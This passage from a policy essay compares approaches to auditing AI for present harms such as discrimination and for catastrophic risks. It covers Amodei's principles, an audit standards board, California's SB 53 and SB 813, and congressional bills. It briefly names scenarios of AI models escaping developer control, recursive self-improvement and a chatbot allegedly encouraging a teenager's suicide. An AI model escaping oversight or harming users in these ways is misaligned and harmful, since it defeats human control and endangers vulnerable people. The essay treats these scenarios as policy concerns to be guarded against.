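Most of this would fall on the few developers of large general-purpose models. Barrett and colleagues expected little or no extra cost for the many companies that make small, specialised systems, which partly addresses CDT Europe's concern about companies with hardly any testers.

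The additions also partly meet Khlaaf's demand for claims that evidence could contradict. An auditor can check whether a company wrote down a scenario, assigned someone to it and ran the tests it had promised, even though the auditor cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues deliberately accepted steps that a company can document where nobody can measure the risk itself. A company could still keep excellent records of a danger and do very little about it, so auditors would have to check what it did next.

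Barrett and colleagues devote a whole part of their guidance to human rights. They ask companies to look for effects on equality, privacy, free expression and decent work, and to give people harmed by their systems a way to complain. Their severity scale also includes biased decisions that affect a large share of a population at once. One reason they give for combining human rights with catastrophic risks is that catastrophes often harm disadvantaged people most. This early and detailed proposal for a catastrophic-risk standard therefore gives such risks more attention while still covering present harms.

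Some of the gaps that Barrett and Kolt described have since narrowed. After they wrote, NIST published its 2024 profile for generative AI, and the EU's AI Act, which Kolt had analysed in draft, now includes duties for systemic risk.

Current proposals go much further than voluntary guidance. In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation should follow five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out in detail:

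- Companies would assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or begin to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
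- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own capabilities without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one.
- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

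Amodei's argument for compulsion is similar to Kolt's argument about racing. Amodei thinks self-regulation should not be relied on as a complete solution, because even if most companies behave safely, one unsafe company could endanger everybody. Amodei also reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better models, and that it has moved the start of its next training run from November to January.

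OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also supports parts of this case. It calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and says that no single company should decide the pace of progress.

When Anthropic made an earlier set of proposals in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first accusation is less persuasive when applied to small competitors, because the June plan would mostly exempt start-ups. According to Quartz (2026), it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The accusation is harder to dismiss for large companies close behind, because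 limits on the pace of progress could help whoever is ahead when the limits begin.

The June plan's tests concerned biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. State law could still address present harms, but how well it protected people would depend on where they lived.

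### Comparing a certain loss with an unlikely one

Someone who accepts all these arguments still has to show that severe risks deserve priority over present harms. The usual method is to compare expected losses, the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. In an example with invented figures, a present harm costs society $50 million a year, and a possible disaster would cost $100 billion.

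| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss per year | Compared with the certain 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | Twice as large |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 million | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | One-fifth as large |

The ranking changes at 1 in 2,000, and nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster that precisely. Waiting for data would hardly help. Even a century without a disaster would be little evidence of whether the annual chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, because the probability of such a century is about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second.

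Nuclear regulators already work with very small probabilities. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. AI researchers cannot yet calculate comparable figures for a loss of human control over AI.

The table also leaves out how much a standard would reduce each harm. Suppose a standard for the present harm would prevent half of it, saving 25 million a year, while a standard for the disaster would reduce its chance by a tenth. Even if that chance were 1 in 1,000, the second standard would save only 10 million a year. Anyone who argues from the size of a catastrophe also needs some evidence that the proposed tests and safeguards would make it less likely.

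Two considerations make the case for the disaster standard stronger than the table suggests. One is risk aversion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100 million, but most people give large losses more weight than that, which is why homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back. If a government counted each dollar lost in the disaster as three dollars, the ranking would flip at a disaster probability of 1 in 6,000 instead of 1 in 2,000.

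The other consideration is irreversibility. A government that wrongly neglects the present harm loses 50 million dollars and can correct its policy the following year, although some victims will never recover what they lost. If it wrongly neglects a disaster that ends in extinction or a permanent loss of control, it cannot correct its policy afterward. It makes sense to give up something extra to keep the ability to change course. However, the same reasoning can count against strict rules, because deaths that occur while regulation delays a medicine are irreversible too.

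Risk aversion and irreversibility change the probability at which the ranking flips, but the ranking still depends on some probability. Kolt therefore turns to the maximin principle, which doesn't require one. A regulator using it compares the worst possible outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Kolt follows here, thinks maximin is usually a poor guide to public policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities. Kolt rejects the stricter idea of putting safety above everything else, because doing without a technology has drawbacks and risks too.

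Maximin gives no way to dismiss far-fetched catastrophes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. Governments have to set priorities, so they need some reason to take one terrible possibility more seriously than another.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that published probabilities of AI catastrophe provide that reason. Like Müller and Spielkamp, they object that there are no similar past events to count. They add that there is no well-tested theory of how AI would cause human extinction, so the probabilities rest only on personal judgment. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers at all.

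Supporters of standards for severe risks can reply that an unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high. Someone who cannot trust an estimate of 1 in 1,000 has no better grounds for trusting 1 in 10,000, or for assuming that the chance is zero. Amodei would add that the chance depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on what governments require, so a single number could not settle what governments should require. Both replies are sound, but they show only that the risk might be large, not that it should take priority over a harm that is certainly happening.

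Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Several of Amodei's principles would probably qualify. Incident reports and independent cybersecurity tests, for example, are useful against the AI-run intrusions that already happen. But a limit on how fast the whole industry may advance would delay useful products for very little benefit if the risk were negligible. To justify such a limit, its supporters need at least a rough estimate of the probability, or an argument for acting on the worst case without one.

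## The case for one regime, and the proposed audit standards board

Supporters of a single regime think nobody should have to choose between present harms and future risks. Organisations routinely manage both likely problems and unlikely disasters. People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, and if those who want AI regulated fight each other, they may lose to those who oppose regulation. Manheim and colleagues make the fullest proposal for a suitable institution. They want an audit standards board, a permanent independent body that would write and keep revising standards for AI audits.

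### Managing both kinds of risk at once

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, sort the hostile reactions to such warnings into five objections: the risks are speculative, and the warnings distract from present harms, are a tactic to avoid regulation, keep society from enjoying AI's benefits, and feed hype. Only the first objection concerns the size of the risk, while the others concern the motives for warning about it or the effects of doing so. Sætra and Danaher want people to argue about these things separately, which is sensible because a self-serving warning can still be correct.

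To assess the risks, Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management, in which a company places each risk on a matrix of likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate extinction caused by runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in overall impact. The company then puts effort into each risk in proportion to its level, and checks that its responses fit together. It can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. For example, they say competent managers at a chemicals manufacturer would work on both the risk of a spill tomorrow and the risk that its carbon-heavy business won't survive the coming decades.

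The manufacturer, however, has managers who can settle its budget. Society has nobody in that position for AI, and the matrix puts extinction and bias in different corners without showing which deserves more money. Placing extinction on the matrix also requires estimating its probability, which Müller and Spielkamp, among others, think nobody can do reliably. The matrix is more useful for identifying where people disagree. For example, a critic could accept that extinction is possible but argue that society should tolerate the risk for now, which Sætra and Danaher treat as a legitimate outcome.

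Some critics would refuse to take part. They regard risk assessment as political, because choosing what to measure favours some people's concerns over others'. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that a shared matrix would persuade such critics, but think there may be a slim chance of a truce on a few policies, including algorithm audits.

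### Agreeing on audits without agreeing on why

The idea of such a truce comes from Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrow a term from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy but not on the principles behind it. They write that such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. These agreements suit situations where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, two people can support the same rule that researchers be careful about publishing AI work, one because criminals could exploit it and the other because it could eventually lead to the open release of far more advanced systems.

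Stix and Maas also cite three historical cases. A public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced debate about nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to influence policy. By contrast, scientists and lawyers at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA, and experts united against anti-ballistic missile systems helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Three selected cases cannot show that unity caused success. The biologists at Asilomar were also largely making rules for their own laboratories, which is easier than persuading a legislature to regulate someone else's. Still, Stix and Maas plausibly warn that officials who hear experts quarrelling will treat them as competing interest groups.

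Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that when "doomers" and "ethicists" attack each other, they help lobbyists who dismiss them both. A venture capitalist's manifesto popular in Silicon Valley, for instance, listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner looked for policies that each side could support on its own terms, including independent auditing. They suggested an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets.

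Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that a single policy might also reduce both kinds of risk because the causes overlap. One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan describe software that a health system wanted to use to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do much greater damage. The other causes are weak accountability and the competition between companies that Kolt also describes.

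But problems with the same cause may still need different tests. An auditor could have found the fault in the health software by comparing patients' records, but that comparison would show very little about whether an advanced model might resist human control.

California provides some evidence on the political argument. In *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a bill on audit standards, the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how legislators tried to require independent audits in bills on automated decisions, bias in health care, companion chatbots and catastrophic risks from frontier models. The chatbot and frontier bills became law in 2025, but without the audits that earlier versions had required. Industry associations opposing a further bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors.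 The committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle. The associations have an interest in avoiding audits, so their explanation deserves some suspicion. If it is right, the lack of standards held back advocates of both priorities, and one institution could help them both.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws intended to fill part of the gap. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from performing audits for compliance with state law. AI safety groups supported SB 813, as did the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, which was concerned about bias and misinformation. This looks like an incompletely theorized agreement, in which groups support the same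 measure for different reasons.

But a broad coalition isn't always necessary. Earlier in 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill that requires large frontier developers to have annual outside audits of how they handle catastrophic risks. The bill did not cover discrimination, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down suddenly, because nobody has settled how far it extends, and that it can cut short a debate that might have led to a better policy. The worst result is an agreement on something like "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. "Independent audits" could become equally empty if its supporters never decide what auditors should examine.

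### Why fixed standards go out of date

Deciding once what auditors should examine would not be enough for Manheim and colleagues. They give four reasons why a standard that somebody writes and then leaves alone will fail against both current harms and speculative risks:

- AI products change. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then to a version that could interpret images, and then to one that could also generate them. A standard written for the original product would have missed much of what the later one could do.
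- Abilities emerge unexpectedly as models grow. Image generators became able to produce legible words inside pictures, so auditors may now need to check them for biased language, which used to be a question only for text models.
- People find new uses for a model, including harmful ones, and build it into new products. Tests designed around the old uses miss the new ones.
- The surrounding technology moves. A model that can write programs may be no help to a bioterrorist today but become dangerous once better software for biological design is available, even though the model itself has not changed.

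These reasons are strongest for general-purpose models. A tool that only ranks job applicants has fewer unexpected abilities, and comparing how often it passes men and women is a sensible test whatever model it uses. Tests of outcomes probably stay useful longer than tests of abilities, so a fixed standard would do less harm to audits of hiring tools than to audits of frontier models.

Companies can also game fixed tests. If a standard allows bias up to some number, and reducing bias costs money, companies have a reason to stop just below the limit. If a test becomes public, its questions can end up in a model's training data. Even if they don't, a company that has seen the questions can choose whichever version of its model does best on them. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, because OpenAI had secret access to the questions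 and many of the answers. A board would have to keep some of its tests confidential, which is hard to reconcile with the open process that Manheim and colleagues want.

They also complain that there are too many inconsistent standards and nobody to say which are obsolete. Later evidence fits this description. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor should be. But about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, which are normally common in a young field. The review shows that researchers have not converged, but it does not show that the variety does harm.

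Manheim and colleagues have softened their claim of harm. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they called creating auditing standards "actively harmful", arguing that it multiplies inconsistent standards that nobody heeds. In the abstract of the 2025 article, they say that current approaches "can be" harmful, although in the body they still describe the current way of developing standards as harmful without that qualification. The milder version suits their proposal better, since a standards board would spend most of its time creating standards.

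### What the board would ask of auditors

Manheim and colleagues call for auditing the process as well as the product, changing the industry's safety culture, and empowering a standing body instead of prescribing a standard procedure.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine how a company develops a model, because the finished model may not show how it was made. For example, someone can tamper with training data in ways that nobody can detect afterwards. Regulators of medicines and nuclear power oversee the whole design process for similar reasons. AI auditors would begin with a company's governance and data collection, and continue through training, release and everyday use. They might test unfinished versions of a model, because its abilities can jump during training. They could also ask the developer to predict those abilities, then compare the predictions with the results. Much of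 this work would address both present harms and future risks. For instance, an auditor with access to the training data can look for both bias and tampering.

The proposal calls for a safety culture because audits achieve little in a company that resents them and may deceive its auditors or do the minimum to satisfy them. Auditors would therefore survey employees about risks, read the company's internal records of safety problems and check that it has clear procedures for stopping a training run. They would report a serious fault even if the company had corrected it before release, much as financial auditors report a material misstatement that a company has since corrected. They would also be suspicious of a company that had not found any faults itself.

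Manheim and colleagues hope that AI companies will come to resemble airlines and nuclear operators, for which a safety failure is also a business failure. A safety failure is more likely to hurt business when the public hears about it. Plane crashes make the news, but applicants may never find out that software wrongly rejected them, so its maker may lose no customers. It may therefore take more outside pressure to build a company culture that guards against discrimination than one that guards against spectacular accidents.

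A standing body would answer new questions as they came up. American accountants can already ask the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) for guidance on unfamiliar transactions, and the US workplace safety agency writes letters explaining how its requirements apply to new cases. The AI board would do the same for auditors, and could design audits in three layers. Take a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to help diagnose patients:

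- A system audit would check the model itself against baseline criteria for ethics, safety and transparency. It could include tests for bias and for dangerous abilities.
- A governance audit would examine how the companies involved make decisions and deal with problems, adapted to the industry in question.
- An application audit would apply additional medical standards, because a diagnostic error can injure someone.

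In the application layer, standards rise with the stakes. Manheim and colleagues would set higher standards for a model that designs dental implants than for one that designs car parts, and lower standards still for one that makes content for online games. A general-purpose model that can do all three could fall under several sets of standards. The layers are new in the 2025 article, as the preprint proposed audits of particular applications but no overall scheme.

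The board would prefer principles to fixed rules. A rule might require a company to say whether it used a particular safety method. A principle of transparency would require it to explain how it made the system safe, so a company with a newer and better method could report that instead. Manheim and colleagues cite accounting research that found principles led to better audits, though they accept that some minimum rules will be necessary, such as rules on registering training plans in advance. But principles give auditors more discretion, and an auditor who depends on a company for fees may use it in that company's favor. Rules also make it easier to meet Khlaaf's demand for claims that evidence could contradict.

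### Accounting as a model

The industries that Manheim and colleagues want to copy offer different lessons. American aviation officials assess what employees think of their company's safety culture, and nuclear regulators oversee culture as well as equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug manufacturers regularly and publishes the results. Medicines also show the danger of inconsistent national standards, which have raised costs and done the most harm in poorer countries. Accounting shows that outsiders can have wide access to a company's private records without making them public.

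Accounting is the closest model, but it divides the work between two boards. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US government agency NTIA, describes the arrangement. FASB, a private non-profit body, writes accounting standards, which govern how companies report their finances. The PCAOB writes the standards for auditing those reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees both.

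Manheim and colleagues mistakenly refer to FASB as an audit board, and the error matters for AI. A body like the PCAOB could tell auditors how to sample a hiring tool's decisions, or how to run an experiment on whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but it would not tell them how much bias or help is acceptable. Deciding that is closer to FASB's job, and AI has no generally accepted body that does it. An AI audit standards board would have to either decide what is acceptable itself or leave that question, the most disputed one, to someone else.

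The PCAOB also gets its power from the law. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Audit firms must register with it, and it can inspect and punish them. A board that a coalition set up voluntarily would have none of these powers unless a government granted them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to this legal model, with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. These include both present harms and future risks, but discrimination has no category of its own, and the audits would apply only to frontier developers. A company that makes a simple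 hiring tool would need a different auditor and different standards.

### What the proposal leaves open

Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding, membership and powers to a future coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies. The coalition would also decide whether the board should accredit auditors or only publish standards. Giving the companies a part in designing their own oversight is an obvious weakness. Manheim and colleagues think a safety culture needs the industry's cooperation, and they admit that a board would not by itself solve regulatory capture. Because the board would work openly, outsiders could at least see whether the industry was making progress.

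Their article also gives two accounts of what an audit is for. In one, an audit only establishes facts. A financial audit that finds a company insolvent has succeeded, and the equivalent AI audit would report what a system can do and leave regulators to act. In the other, standards bodies would define tests that models must pass, and failing one would halt a model's development or release. A board with that power would be close to a regulator, and companies would have much stronger reasons to try to control it.

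*Outsider Oversight* (2022), an earlier study of audit systems in other industries, lists five features that an audit system needs to settle: what auditors examine, how they stay independent of the companies, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards bind them, and what has to happen after they report. A standards board mainly supplies the professional standards, which leaves much still to be designed. Manheim and colleagues partly address access and reporting, but they don't say who would choose and pay the auditors.

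The version of California's SB 813 that legislators considered in July 2026 proposed a seven-member commission. Its members would be representatives of a larger AI business, a smaller AI business, academia, civil society and workers, plus the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board. The commission would write minimum standards for complying with existing law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond what that law requires, and would review its standards at least once a year.

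The California Chamber of Commerce objected that "no seven individuals" could have enough expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and everything else. It pointed out that established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber is right about the expertise, but a standing board is supposed to avoid taking many years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that working groups could draft individual standards for the commission, which would help with expertise but slow the process somewhat.

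The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, complained that a Californian regime would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. Manheim and colleagues make much the same complaint about existing standards. A new board reduces fragmentation only if other bodies agree to follow it; otherwise it is one more source of standards.

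Even an established board is exposed to politics. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB through a budget bill. They dropped the plan when the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it would need 60 votes, according to Radical Compliance's *DC Dithers Over PCAOB, State AI Laws* (2025). In February 2026 the Trump administration gave the board new leadership, and by May it was resetting its priorities, as Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports. An AI board would be newer and probably more controversial. If it covered both present harms and future risks, a change of leadership could weaken audits for either across the whole industry.

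The proposal's largest gap is that Manheim and colleagues give no rule for dividing effort between present harms and future risks. If a board could write ten standards in a year, the article would give it no basis for deciding how many should cover discrimination and how many biological weapons. The July version of SB 813 partly addressed this problem by having the commission give priority to systems and uses that state law already covered, so legislators would largely set its agenda. Its advanced standards would have to account for the likelihood and severity of harms and the people affected, but the bill did not specify how to weigh these factors.

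Accounting boards have an easier task, because financial audits mainly serve investors and measure almost everything in money. An auditor can compare an error in a company's debts with one in its inventory. AI audits would serve job applicants, patients and the general public, and there is no agreed unit for comparing a wrongly rejected applicant with a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. A board could still decide openly how to divide its effort between present harms and future risks, after hearing from both sides, and change the division as evidence came in. That would improve on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, which leave the choice to each company.

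## The case for separate regimes

Supporters of separate regimes would have different institutions write and enforce the standards for present harms and for future risks, so that no single body has to weigh rejected job applicants against the risk of an epidemic. Someone, usually a legislature, would still have to decide how much money each institution gets. Legislatures already make such comparisons whenever they fund hospitals and armies from one budget.

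Frase (2023) gave an early statement of the idea behind separate regimes in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a research agenda from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Frase writes that no simple assessment could suit every kind of AI, because systems differ in what they do, what they produce, and what data and tools their makers used. The examples range from software that diagnoses car trouble, through software that screens job applicants, to systems that assist the highest levels of government. MeriTalk reports that Elham Tabassi, then a NIST official, made a similar point about bias alone, saying that its definition varies from one use to another.

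Frase's argument rests on the variety of products, not on a contrast between present harms and future risks. Taken alone, it supports having dozens of different tests but offers little guidance on how many institutions should run them. Frase also hopes for assessment processes general enough to adapt to many systems, which a single regime could pursue too. To justify separate institutions, supporters need to show that the differences between tests match the division between present harms and future risks.

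### What differs between the two kinds of audit

A hiring audit examines how software is used for a particular job. The same software might treat men and women equally when it ranks warehouse workers and unequally when it ranks nurses, so the auditor needs to know the job and the applicants. A test for dangerous abilities examines a model and its developer, often before anyone knows who will use the model or for what.

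The evidence differs too. If a hiring tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the women's rate is 80% of the men's, right at the "four-fifths" line that American agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. An auditor can calculate this without knowing how the software works. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so testers have to infer the danger from experiments on how much a model helps novices. A hiring audit can go wrong because the company never recorded its applicants' sex or race, while an ability test can go wrong because the testers failed to draw out abilities that a determined criminal would.

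Few people are expert in both present harms and future risks. For tests related to national security, the US government set up a taskforce with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it included more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Judging whether a hiring tool treats women fairly requires different experts, such as employment lawyers, who would be little help with a nerve agent.

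Secrecy is a better reason for separate institutions. Applicants and their lawyers can use a bias audit only if they can read it, whereas a detailed report on how a model helped somebody make a pathogen could help someone else make one. A body that did both kinds of work could easily apply its security rules to audits that ought to be public. But secrecy can go further than safety requires, since a tester can usually publish a conclusion while withholding the method. The US centre that tests advanced models stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

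Existing law is another reason for separate regimes. A standard for AI discrimination can build on the laws and agencies that already deal with hiring and lending, whereas regulators concerned with a loss of human control would have almost nothing to build on.

Differences in evidence and expertise are weaker grounds for separate institutions, because one organisation can have several departments. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) observes that people trust bridges, medicines and food because they are rigorously assessed, and that established fields developed their evaluation regimes in response to their own crises. Regimes with different origins do not always require separate institutions, however. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration oversees both medicines and most food, and is not expected to test them in the same way.

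### How governments already divide the work

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a broad remit. According to eWeek, its stated goal in November 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes.

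A government spokesperson quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) said that those subjects had "never been priorities for the Institute". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 goal, though it may well describe the staff's priorities. According to The Independent, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start and had built a team of scientists to evaluate serious risks.

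Britain has separated crime and security from fairness, rather than present harms from future risks. Kyle included fraud and child sexual abuse in the institute's work, along with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and announced a team on criminal misuse. The letter also mentioned possible risks from the models themselves. AI-made abuse imagery, a well-documented harm, is therefore grouped with catastrophic risks.

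The American counterpart changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Six months earlier, CDT Europe had objected that the evidence for several of these was thin. MacKenzie, in the advocacy group statement *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, nonetheless saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. The centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that it still evaluates advanced models and has a role in the government's framework for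 testing them before release.

American states have drawn the line in legislation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
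- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

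Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law applied regardless of the model's size. New York City had already required bias audits of hiring tools. The EU's AI Act sets different duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

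Three bills on advanced models were under discussion in Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
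| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Separate regimes can coexist only if the law for one does not cancel the law for the other, and a federal law about severe risks could affect state laws about present harms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft published in June by two members of Congress would have overridden state laws for three years. The current bills would all leave stronger state laws in place. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan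 AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Voluntary practice follows a similar pattern. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They have set no deadline for finishing the audits. The agreement does not include companies that sell only hiring software.

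### Why a narrow mandate appeals

Supporters of separate regimes think that a narrow mandate is easier to staff, pass and enforce. Hogarth's account of the British institute supports the point about staff, since a body's leaders know whom to hire when they know which risks it covers. But a body with a narrow mandate will still get poor results if the government doesn't fund it properly. CAISSI has a narrow mandate too, and it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. ABC News reports that it had no permanent leader in November 2026.

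Colorado's discrimination law probably ran into more trouble than the states' frontier laws because it asked more of more people. Three states have enacted rules for frontier developers, while Colorado's legislature postponed its law from February to June 2026, before anyone had to comply, and the fight over narrowing it continued into 2026. The frontier laws mostly require disclosure and reporting, and they apply to very few companies, as would the original FRONTIER Act. One of its sponsors stressed that it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Colorado's law affected employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, all of whom could complain to their legislators. A law that demanded as much about catastrophic risks from as many companies might have done no better.

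Narrow definitions help with enforcement because a company can tell whether a rule applies to it, but they can also leave a regulator with very little to enforce. In October 2026 Politico described a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The numerical thresholds are clear enough, but a regulator might know that a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens and still be unable to show that an attack was imminent.

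Separate audits also keep a good record on common harms from hiding a neglected danger. At one oil refinery, managers watched everyday injury rates, and a good record on those hid a danger they had neglected.

### A harm that fits neither regime

Two narrow regimes can miss harms such as chatbots' part in self-harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Bad answers could affect that many people, though the estimate doesn't measure how many the chatbot helped or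 harmed.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover suicides to which a chatbot contributed. If there were 60 in a year, they would count as 60 incidents with one death each, not a single incident with more than 50. Encouraging self-harm is also not on the law's list of incidents. Colorado's law would not have covered these deaths either, because it applied to decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not to chatbot conversations.

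Auditors have to both test the model and examine the product in use. Testers can ask a model directly about suicide and see how it answers, much as they test for dangerous abilities. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a test that asks only single questions could miss the problem. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, has testers pose as teenagers and examines a product's features, default settings and design choices as well as the model. Fixing the problems they find may require changes to the product and the model.

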